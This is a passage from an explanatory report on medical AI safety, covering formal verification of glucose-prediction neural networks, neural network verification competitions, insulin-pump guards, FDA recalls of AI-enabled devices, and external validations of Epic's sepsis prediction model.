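| 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.10 |

Above a dose of 0.4, more insulin raises the prediction. Testing at ordinary glucose levels would never reveal this. Even at *g* = 0.2, a tester who tried only a zero dose and the maximum dose would see the prediction fall from 0.20 to 0.10 and conclude that the network responds correctly to insulin.

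### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Like a static analyser, a verifier can cover every value of *g* and *u* by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. This is bound propagation. For *g* between 0.6 and 1 and *u* between 0 and 1, it goes through the formula one operation at a time:

- 0.5*u* lies between 0 and 0.5, so *g* − 0.5*u* lies between 0.1 and 1.
- That range contains no negative numbers, so ReLU leaves it unchanged.
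- 0.1*u* lies between 0 and 0.1, so the prediction lies between 0.1 and 1.1.

The true range is 0.2 to 1. The calculated range is wider because its upper end was calculated with *u* as 0 in one place and 1 in another. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that such errors are acceptable because anything that holds for every value in the wider range also holds for every value in the true one. The wider range can again cause false alarms, such as a warning that the prediction might reach 1.05.

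More precise tools carry formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Here, the formula *g* − 0.4*u* combines both uses of *u* and gives the exact range, 0.2 to 1. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, these tools enclose its output between two straight lines, which again makes the range somewhat too wide.

To check the insulin rule, the verifier needs bounds on the slope, meaning how much the prediction changes per unit of *u*. The slope is −0.4 where the ReLU is active and +0.1 where its output is stuck at zero. Branch and bound divides the inputs into smaller regions until the bounds settle each one:

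1. Over all inputs, *g* − 0.5*u* lies between −0.5 and 1. The slope could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.1, so the rule is undecided.
2. Split at *g* = 0.5. In the upper half, *g* − 0.5*u* is never negative, so the slope is −0.4 and the rule holds there.
3. The lower half is still undecided. Split it again, at *g* = 0.25 and *u* = 0.5.
4. Where *g* is at most 0.25 and *u* at least 0.5, *g* − 0.5*u* is never positive. The slope is +0.1 throughout, so any two different doses in this region break the rule.

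The verifier can stop there, because one counterexample disproves the rule. Instead of splitting the inputs, it can split on the neuron, checking one case where the ReLU is active and another where it is not. Each neuron can double the number of cases, as each yes-or-no variable does in model checking, so the method is practical only if good bounds settle huge numbers of cases at once.

### What Kushner and colleagues found

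The glucose networks took 14 inputs, seven sensor readings and seven insulin amounts from the previous 30 minutes, and predicted glucose 60 minutes ahead. The basic design, M1, had two layers of eight neurons and about 200 trained parameters. M2 processed glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. Kushner and colleagues trained both on data from people with type 1 diabetes in a clinical trial.

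Each check used two identical copies of the network. Both received the same inputs, except that one of the seven insulin amounts was up to 0.1 units higher for the second copy. A solver then looked for the largest amount by which the second prediction could exceed the first. If that maximum was zero or less, the rule held for that insulin amount. Otherwise, the solver's answer was a counterexample. The search allowed any glucose readings between 40 and 400 mg/dL that changed by at most 25 mg/dL from one reading to the next.

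M1 and M2 both failed the check. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. In one early counterexample, glucose zigzagged from 176 down to 77 mg/dL with almost no insulin, which patients' readings seldom do. The researchers therefore repeated the check with 10,800 glucose sequences from the trial, letting only the insulin vary, and the worst violations were nearly as large.

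In one of these sequences, glucose had just dropped to 43 mg/dL, well below the normal range of 70 to 180. Increasing the insulin dose given 15 minutes earlier from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the predicted glucose from 181.4 to 207.7 mg/dL. The controller cannot change that earlier dose, but the higher prediction would favour giving more insulin to someone whose glucose was already dangerously low. The last reading was 29 mg/dL below the one before, a larger drop than the researchers considered clinically reasonable in five minutes. It may have been a sensor error, but a device in use has to cope with those too.

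The violations were smaller when glucose was between 180 and 300, and larger in the normal and low ranges. Kushner and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data. Almost half the readings were high, and people with high glucose often take insulin without eating, so the records show insulin's real effect. Only 6% of readings were low. The networks were therefore least reliable where extra insulin is most dangerous, and a test set drawn from the same data would contain few low readings.

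### The cost of building the rule in

A third network, M3, had M2's structure, but its weights were constrained so that its predictions always followed the rule. The weights leading from the insulin inputs had to be zero or negative, and all later weights had to be zero or positive. More insulin could then never raise the numbers in the first layer, and no later step could reverse this. Whenever training produced a weight with the wrong sign, the program set it to zero. Doing the same to the toy network would remove the 0.1*u* and leave ReLU(*g* − 0.5*u*), which never rises with insulin.

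| Model | Typical error (root mean square) | Predictions within 20% | Does it obey the insulin rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 46 mg/dL | 63% | No |
| M2 | 47 mg/dL | 62% | No |
| M3 | 46 mg/dL | 61% | Yes, proved |
| Forecast of no change | 56 mg/dL | 58% | Yes, because it ignores insulin |

The guarantee barely reduced accuracy, at least on this dataset. None of the networks was much more accurate than simply assuming that glucose would stay the same for an hour, so the guarantee might reduce a more accurate network's performance by more.

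The last row of the table also shows how weak the rule is. A model that does not respond to insulin at all satisfies it but would be useless for choosing a dose. M3 responded less to insulin than M1 and M2 did. If a model underestimates how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose, the controller will give too many units, which is the harm the rule was meant to prevent. A better specification would also require a minimum effect per unit, but sensitivity to insulin differs between patients and changes over time, so no single minimum is correct.

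### Later work on glucose prediction

Researchers have since used such proofs as evidence in a safety case, the larger argument that a system is safe. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a glucose-prediction network trained on data from 30 simulated patients. The network's developers formally checked eight requirements on its inputs and outputs, and tested another. They gave each layer only eight neurons because larger networks are harder to verify.

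*The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) used Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, to examine what networks had learned about insulin and carbohydrates. This method can expose a wrong pattern in the cases examined, but it doesn't prove anything about other cases.

More recent projects have tried to build physiology into the model from the start, as M3 did in a simple way. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) repeats the warning that models trained only on data may learn patterns that aren't causal. *PMB-NN* (2026) also combines a neural network with a physiological model to forecast glucose. This structure can make sensible behaviour more likely, but a guarantee still requires a proof about the finished model.

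### How far network verification now reaches

An annual competition shows that verification tools have improved greatly since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 16 sets of problems in the main track in 2025. In July 2026, eleven teams worked on 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all. Each problem combined a network, a property and a time limit.

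The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, by finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

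The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results, including one set from a smaller second track:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | Small changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values do not alter the label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two vision transformers | About 70,000 | Very small changes to any pixels do not alter the label | 123 of 200 proved |
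| Six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | Not listed | Small changes to any pixels do not alter the label | 38 of 60 solved |
| Two filters for chatbot and medical questions | About 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not alter its class | 418 proved, 662 disproved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (second track) | 13,000 | Monotonicity | 50 of 50 disproved |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Transformers contain more complicated operations than VGG16, and the team that proposed the transformer problems, which also develops α,β-CROWN, had removed the images on which a simple method already succeeded. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The team had also removed nearly all the transformer cases with counterexamples, and it warns that the set may therefore fail to expose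 unsound tools.

Like M1 and M2, the collision avoidance networks violated monotonicity, and they did so in all 50 problems. The organisers had not yet received a description of these problems, so it is unclear whether the violations would matter to a pilot. Still, the violations suggest that ordinary training does not reliably produce properties like monotonicity.

The glucose networks have about 200 parameters, far fewer than the largest networks the verification tools can now handle, such as VGG16. Even VGG16 is much smaller than a large language model. For glucose prediction, deciding what to prove is harder than handling the size of the network.

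The verifiers also need checking. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. Rounding is part of the difficulty, as it was in the PVS study of number entry. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Robustness and correct diagnosis

Most of the image problems in the competition concern robustness. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) says that the various definitions of robustness share the idea that all inputs within a small region around a given input should get the same label. For a brain scan, the region might contain every image in which each pixel's brightness is within 1/255 of the full scale of its original value.

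A robustness proof is useful protection against noise and deliberate tampering, but it does not show that the label is right. If a network labels a scan with a bleed "normal", the proof shows only that it would give every slightly altered copy the same wrong label.

Researchers measure correctness and robustness together by counting the test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly after small changes. One network in the 2026 competition report labelled 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could also confirm robustness for only 66.0% of the set. For the 17.5% labelled correctly but not confirmed as robust, either some small change altered the label or the verifier ran out of time.

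This measure covers only the regions around the test images. A scan of another patient, or of the same patient on a different machine, differs from all of those images by far more than 1/255 per pixel. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate how often a network will misclassify inputs in use by combining evidence about robustness with a description of how often each kind of input occurs. The estimate is reliable only if that description is accurate, and dataset shift can make the description outdated.

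### Proofs about the whole loop

A network verifier normally checks one prediction or decision at a time, but an overdose can build up over many doses. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network sets the dose based on the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

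The proof has two parts. A network verifier checks that the current concentration plus the highest amount the new dose could add never exceeds the safe limit. For example, if the limit is 20 and the concentration is 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. The theorem prover Rocq then shows that if every dose satisfies this condition, the concentration stays within the limit forever. The argument requires doses to be far enough apart for each one to peak before the next.

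The result applies to a simplified model of the body. The model assumes that the body absorbs the drug gradually, as from a tablet, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections into a vein. The same dose then produces a higher peak than the model predicts. The proof also assumes that the patient's elimination rate is fixed, although it can fall if the kidneys begin to fail. A network that never gave any vancomycin would also satisfy the safety property, but it would leave the infection untreated.

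Insulin would be harder, because meals and exercise also change glucose, often in ways the controller cannot measure. An alternative to proof is to gather statistical evidence by simulating many patients. *SENTIL* (2026) ran an insulin pump model through 1,000 simulated days, with different patients and levels of sensor noise, in 4.3 minutes. If a property held on all 1,000 random days, it could still fail on about 0.3% of days, or roughly one day a year. That estimate holds only if the simulated patients are realistic.

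### A guard around the network

Instead of proving something about the network, engineers can put ordinary code between it and the pump. A simple guard might follow these rules, with limits chosen here only for illustration:

- If the latest sensor reading is missing, more than ten minutes old or below 70 mg/dL, deliver nothing.
- Otherwise, deliver the network's dose, but never more than 0.2 units at a time or 2 units in any two hours.

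Without the two-hour limit, 0.2 units every five minutes would add up to 4.8 units in two hours. Engineers could prove that the guard never orders more than 2 units in that time, whatever the network's output. The proof would not depend on the network's weights, so it would still hold after retraining.

Even code this short can contain a mistake. If the network's arithmetic goes wrong, its output may be a special value called "not a number". Testing whether this value is larger than any number always gives false, so the instruction "if the dose is above 0.2, reduce it to 0.2" would leave it unchanged. An attempted proof would fail on this case, and the programmer would know to add a check.

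A guard can also limit the prediction instead of the dose. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* divides the possible inputs into regions, uses a trusted model to calculate bounds for each region, and forces the network's output to stay within them. One of its three case studies is an artificial pancreas. If the trusted model is wrong about a patient, the bounds will be wrong too.

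The dose guard would protect a patient from many of the failures that Kushner and colleagues found. When the reading dropped to 43, the guard would have stopped the insulin regardless of the prediction. But M1 and M2 also broke the rule at normal glucose levels, where the guard would allow any dose within its limits. Two units could be harmless before a large meal but dangerous before a long run. A lower dose limit would prevent more overdoses but also block doses that patients need, so choosing the limit requires clinical judgment and can't be settled by proof.

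Stopping the pump also does not remove insulin already in the body, which may keep lowering glucose for hours. A better guard would estimate how much insulin is still active and stop the pump earlier, but it would then rely on another model of the patient.

Neither the guard nor a perfect network would protect a patient from a false sensor reading within the normal range. Suppose a patient's glucose is 60 but the sensor reads 120. The reading is recent and above 70, so the guard allows the network's dose, which may be right for someone at 120. A check for sudden jumps would catch some faulty sensors, but not one that had drifted slowly. Detecting slow drift takes a separate measurement, such as a finger-prick blood test.

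## Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The glucose networks in these studies were research models. Recalls are again the main public evidence of failure for learned components in products on sale. Several research groups have matched recalls to the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, which are authorized devices that use artificial intelligence or machine learning. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, report a total of 1,357 AI-enabled devices by 5 December 2025, with 78% in radiology.

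Many entries on the list are programs that read scans, but others are whole machines, such as a PET/CT scanner in which a learned component may do only one job. If the manufacturer recalls the scanner because its table jams, that still counts as a recall of an AI-enabled device.

### Why the totals differ

Chen and colleagues, who also counted recalls of conventional devices, found 162 recalls among 878 AI-enabled devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls among 950 devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts recalled devices instead of recalls, and reports 43 among 903. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues,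 2025) uses an older version of the list, and is useful mainly because it gives a reason for recall for each recalled device.

| Study | Devices covered | Recalls | Devices recalled | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 878, to March 2024, 510(k) only | 162 | Not given | Compared the FDA's cause labels with those for other devices |
| Lee | 950, on the list in November 2024 | 182 | 60 (6.3%) | Modelled the odds that a device ever had a recall |
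| Ren | 903, to August 2024 | Not given | 43 (4.8%) | Modelled the time from authorization to recall |
| Lin | 691, to July 2023 | 113 | 40 (5.8%) | Read the stated reasons |

Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, while Ren's method counts each recalled device once. If a maker corrects one fault in four scanners, Lee's method gives at least four recalls and Ren's gives four recalled devices. If the maker corrects a single scanner on four occasions, Lee's method again gives four, but Ren's gives one.

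Repeat recalls are common. The recalled devices in Lee's study averaged three recalls each. In Lin's study, one device had 27 of the 113 recalls, and four devices together had almost half. A percentage of recalls can therefore mostly reflect a few devices.

It is less clear why Lee found 60 recalled devices and Ren only 43 on nearly the same list. Lee's team searched the recall database about three months later, but that probably added only a few. Ren's team reused data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which divides the list into recalled devices and devices "available for clinical use". Ren's team likewise describes the recalled devices as "formally withdrawn from the market". This is a misunderstanding, since most software recalls are updates, and it may have led those who compiled the data to miss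 some corrections.

### How soon recalls came

In Lee's study, 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate an earlier study found for all 510(k) devices. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days from authorization to recall.

These figures could be misleading because so many of the devices were new. If the FDA cleared a device in January 2024, any recall by that November came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues also calculated a survival curve, which allows for this. It shows that makers recalled 3.4% of devices in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. The yearly risk roughly halved after the first year, so recalls do seem to come early.

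Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that 510(k) review may overlook early failures of AI. Repeated clearances are another possible explanation. A device can receive several over its life, as Lin and colleagues note, and each has its own entry on the list. If a maker gets clearance for a new version of an old scanner and then recalls the whole range over a worn part, the new version appears to have failed early.

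### Root-cause labels

The FDA gave 68 of Chen's 162 recalls the label "software design", and another seven had labels for software changes, so 75 recalls (46%) had a software cause. A further 37 were still "under investigation by firm". The software share is 60% if those 37 are excluded, and would be 69% if they all turned out to be software faults.

Only 9% of recalls across all 510(k) devices had a software cause, but many of those devices contain no software. Chen and colleagues also compared AI-enabled devices with a group of "software-related" devices, in which 39% of recalls had a software cause. They built that group partly by searching the cause labels for the word "software", which raised its percentage. The gap between this 39% and the 46% for AI-enabled devices is therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI.

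A bigger problem is that none of the FDA's 42 labels is specifically for faulty training data, dataset shift or model error. Six labels concern software, and they cover its design, changes, manufacture, deployment and the environment it runs in. If a network missed bleeds in children because it was trained only on data from adults, the FDA would probably label the recall "software design", the same label it would give a program that divides by zero. Nobody can tell from the labels how many of the 68 recalls were of each kind.

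Chen and colleagues attribute many of the recalls to hidden assumptions in algorithms, such as diagnostic thresholds, and recommend continuous monitoring because AI devices may change as they learn. Monitoring may well be good advice, but their counts are not evidence for it. They acknowledge that the public databases lack detail on software faults and on how performance changes in use.

Lee puts 109 of the 182 recalls under "diagnostic or measurement errors", but this category describes the effect of a fault, and many faults outside the model can produce a wrong diagnosis. Lin's examples include chemical probes that the maker mixed incorrectly, which gave false positives, and lubricating grease that left dots and lines on head scans from two devices.

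### Do clinical studies prevent recalls?

Lee and Ren both report that devices without clinical evidence were recalled more often. In Ren's data, makers recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a reported clinical performance study (2.6%) and 17 of the 218 without one (7.8%). For the 180 devices whose public documents did not say, the rate was 7.2%. Lee found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

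Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the 510(k) route does not require them, and called this "one of the most important drivers of the recalls".

But hardware could explain much of the difference in recalls between devices with and without clinical studies. In Ren's data, makers recalled 29 of 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%), compared with 14 of 664 that were software alone (2.1%). Devices with hardware have more parts that can fail. If they were also less likely to have a clinical study, the devices without studies would have more recalls even if studies prevented none.

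For example, suppose that studies make no difference, and that machines make up 5% of the devices with a study and 57% of those without. The expected recall rates would then be:

- With a study: 0.05 × 12.1% + 0.95 × 2.1% = 2.6%
- Without a study: 0.57 × 12.1% + 0.43 × 2.1% = 7.8%

These are exactly the rates Ren and colleagues observed. The real split is probably less extreme, but the example shows why a comparison has to account for hardware.

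Ren's statistical model does this by estimating hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups when the other factors in the model are equal. A ratio of 2 means that a device not yet recalled in the first group is twice as likely to be recalled in the next short period as one in the second group. The 95% credible interval contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.

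| Factor | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Usage problem reported | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Information on clinical study missing | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

Only the interval for hardware excludes 1, the value that means no difference. Ren and colleagues used a looser test, counting a factor as raising the risk if there was at least an 80% probability that its ratio exceeded 1. A factor can therefore pass with up to a one-in-five chance that it does not raise the risk. They examined more than 30 factors, so some might have passed by chance, although their method makes this less likely by pulling weak estimates towards 1.

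Their headline finding concerns missing information about studies. They do not list the confirmed absence of a study among the factors that passed the test. For a typical radiology machine with no reported problems, the model predicts a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it has a clinical study and 4.9% if it does not. The second figure is about a third higher than the first, whereas the raw data showed a threefold difference. The gap is smaller partly because the model accounts for hardware and other factors, and partly because the method tends to weaken small effects. Both predictions have wide intervals, from about 1% to 13% with a study and from about 2% to 17% without one.

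Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. This may be why they found a stronger link with validation. It may also partly explain the largest effect they found, that devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Those companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch products too fast. But it may also be that large listed companies make many of the scanners, while start-ups more often sell only software.

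The type of study also complicates the causal claim. Most of the studies with a known design were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the device on existing scans or records. A prospective study, which collects new data from patients, is usually stronger evidence. Yet in Windecker's data, makers recalled 1 of the 193 devices with a retrospective study and 4 of the 53 with a prospective study, a category that includes randomized trials. The recall rate for devices with a prospective study was 7.5%, almost the same as for devices with no study.

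These numbers are very small, and makers may run prospective studies mainly on riskier devices. The study design was also unknown for more than half of the studied devices. Trials that measure whether patients do better are rarer still. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as survival or serious illness. There are too few of these outcome trials to test whether rigorous trials prevent recalls.

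The stated reasons also suggest that many recalls had little to do with clinical evidence. A diagnostic accuracy study is unlikely to reveal a weak battery or a probe handle that cracks, both of which appear in Lin's list. Such a study could reveal that a program misses too many cases, but "low sensitivity" is the example reason for recall for only one of the 40 devices on the list.

### Usage problems

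Ren and colleagues also looked at reports of problems with each device, from the FDA's MAUDE database and from safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. They found reports of usage problems for 12 of the recalled devices, software problems for 11 and output problems for 10. They conclude that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls".

The data do not support this, because a device counts towards the 12 if anyone reported a usage problem with it, whether or not that problem led to the recall. The same device can also count under software and output. Usage leads software by a single device, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no reports in either source.

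The model also treats a reported problem as a fixed feature of the device, so a report that arrived after the recall could still appear to predict it. Some European notices may have announced the same correction as the American recall. This could explain why devices that appeared only in the European notices had a hazard ratio of 4.28.

Usage problems would be important if they were signs of dataset shift. Ren and colleagues suggest that they may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike those in which its maker developed it. To test this, researchers would need to know what each hospital did differently, which the problem codes do not record.

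### Recalls in which a model gave wrong results

Individual FDA records sometimes give more detail than the labels. The clearest example of dataset shift is in the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Emano Flow* (2026). Emano Flow is a smartphone app that uses sound to estimate how fast and how much a patient urinates. Its maker had trained and validated the model on audio with 44,100 samples per second, but from 22 March to 29 May 2026 the app recorded at 48,000.

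A ten-second recording then contained 480,000 samples. At the sampling rate the model was designed for, that many samples last 10.9 seconds, and a 1,000 Hz tone appears as a 919 Hz tone. The model usually overestimated both flow and volume. The company corrected the software, recalculated the affected results and asked clinics to review them, starting with any that had informed a clinical decision.

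The fault was in the ordinary code that supplied the model's input. The model had not changed, and proofs about its behaviour on 44,100-sample audio would still have been valid. The missing requirement was that every recording that reaches the model must have the sampling rate used in training. Engineers could have proved that the app met this requirement, or simply added a line of code to reject any other rate. So formal verification could have prevented this case of dataset shift, because software caused the shift and the correct input was easy to specify.

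The FDA labeled the cause "Software Design Change", as it did for the January 2025 recall of the Ivenix pump. The record lists no clearance number. Lin and colleagues used those numbers to link devices to recalls, so their method would have missed this one.

A similar app had a related problem four years earlier. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1292-2022* (2022), which republishes the agency's data, the ProudP urine-flow app could give low readings that were wrong when a user's iPhone was using Live Listen with AirPods or a hearing aid. The phone processed the sound before the app analysed it. A check on the sampling rate might not have caught this, and a proof about the app's code would have relied on the assumption that the phone did not alter the sound. It is unclear from the record whether ProudP used a learned model.

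In 2021 Caption Health recalled ultrasound software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. According to the FDA record, unintended video frames could get into the analysis and make the estimate wrong. As with Emano Flow, the reported fault was in the model's input.

Other recalls that resemble model failures probably had different causes. RegDataLab's *Z-0583-2026* (2025) describes a recall of DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors assess possible skin cancers, because it might give "incorrect results". Only 9 of 343 units were affected, although the record lists a single software version. A flaw in the model would probably have affected every unit, so a hardware or calibration fault is more likely. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022) describes a recall of CARA, a program that analyses images of the retina, because some of its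 AI features might have lacked marketing approval. The record does not mention wrong results.

The "low sensitivity" case in Lin's list, which led to delays in diagnosis and treatment, is the best candidate for a recall caused by the model itself. But Lin's table identifies the device only by a letter, and something other than the model could have caused the problem.

### Why model errors rarely lead to recalls

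It is often unclear whether a wrong prediction is a malfunction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. A doctor could not discover this from a single patient, and the FDA's reporting system collects incidents one patient at a time.

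The reports are also a poor sample of AI-enabled devices. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports linked to such devices between 2010 and 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. Most concerned a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose meter with an app. No report included the event's location, which makes it hard to see whether a model performs worse in some hospitals than in others.

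When an AI-enabled device gives an obviously wrong result, the model may not be the cause. In January 2019, a HeartFlow analysis, which assesses blood flow to the heart, gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result was wrong, and doctors sent the patient for urgent cardiac catheterization. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst who worked on the case.

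A manufacturer that finds a weakness in a model may correct it without a recall. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. If a company retrains a network because it misses too many bleeds and describes the new version as an improvement, the failure may never appear in the recall database.

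## Two learned components in use: a sepsis predictor and a surgical navigation system

A failing model can stay out of the recall database, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, but independent researchers found that it missed most cases. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received at least 100 reports about it after its makers added AI, but nobody has established whether the AI caused any of the reported injuries.

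### What the outside test of the Epic model found

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that more than half of US hospitals use. The first version of its sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of patient data by a weight fixed in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The study found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's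 own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. The published counts give the following results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
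| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model therefore detected 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly stayed silent for 83% of the other patients (its specificity). Only 12% of its alerts were right, largely because sepsis is uncommon. Out of 1,000 patients:

- About 70 have sepsis, and the model detects 33% of them, or 23.
- The other 930 do not, and the model raises a false alarm for 17% of them, or 158.
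- That makes 181 alerts, of which 23, or about one in eight, are right.

Alerts sent at random would be right 7% of the time, so an alert from the model added little information. For half of the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the model could raise only 23 false alarms among the 930 patients without sepsis, a specificity of 97.5%.

Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 stays, or one in every 38 stays with an alert.

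Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC would have stayed the same because it takes every threshold into account. Epic also pointed to a study from the University of Colorado's health system. According to MedCity News (2021), that study found the model more accurate than the warning score already in use there. Both results could be true, since the older score may have been even less accurate.

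### How a model can learn from doctors' suspicions

To train such a model, developers need labels that record whether each past patient had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains how Epic chose its labels in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model also used antibiotics as an input.

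These choices can make a useless model look good. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have sepsis, and that the model gives every patient a score of 2, which rises to 8 if a doctor orders antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics for nine of the patients with sepsis and nine of the others. If a tester uses each patient's highest score over the whole stay, the AUC is 0.90. If the tester uses only scores from before the order, every patient has the same score and the AUC is 0.50, because the model detects only the antibiotic order, which the doctor already knows about.

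The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a similar result for the real model in a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospitals. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

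The 62% is almost identical to the 0.63 from 2021, and the 87% is slightly above Epic's own range. The timing of the scores could therefore explain the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

Removing antibiotics from the inputs does not fully solve this problem. A doctor who suspects sepsis also orders blood tests, so the existence of a test result can reveal the suspicion, whatever the result is. Labels based on treatment also mark patients with unrecognised sepsis as healthy, so a model that spotted one of them would appear to have raised a false alarm.

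### A different hospital, a different result

Dataset shift probably made the model perform even worse at some hospitals. Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and other hospitals treat different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. Cancer treatment, for example, can disturb white blood cell counts without any infection, so the same count may mean different things in different wards.

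Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). It detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external tests.

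Alerts can also become less reliable if sepsis becomes rarer, even if the model still distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it as well as before. If only 2% of patients had sepsis and the model's sensitivity and specificity were the same as at Michigan, about one alert in 26 would be correct.

Dataset shift and poor labels require different tests. Testing at a new hospital can reveal a shift, but a test that uses the same labels and counts scores from after treatment will repeat the original mistake.

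### Why a proof about the code would not have helped

None of these studies suggests that Epic's software miscalculated the scores. Engineers could have proved that it applied every weight exactly, but neither that proof nor a robustness proof would have revealed the 1,709 sepsis cases the model missed at Michigan.

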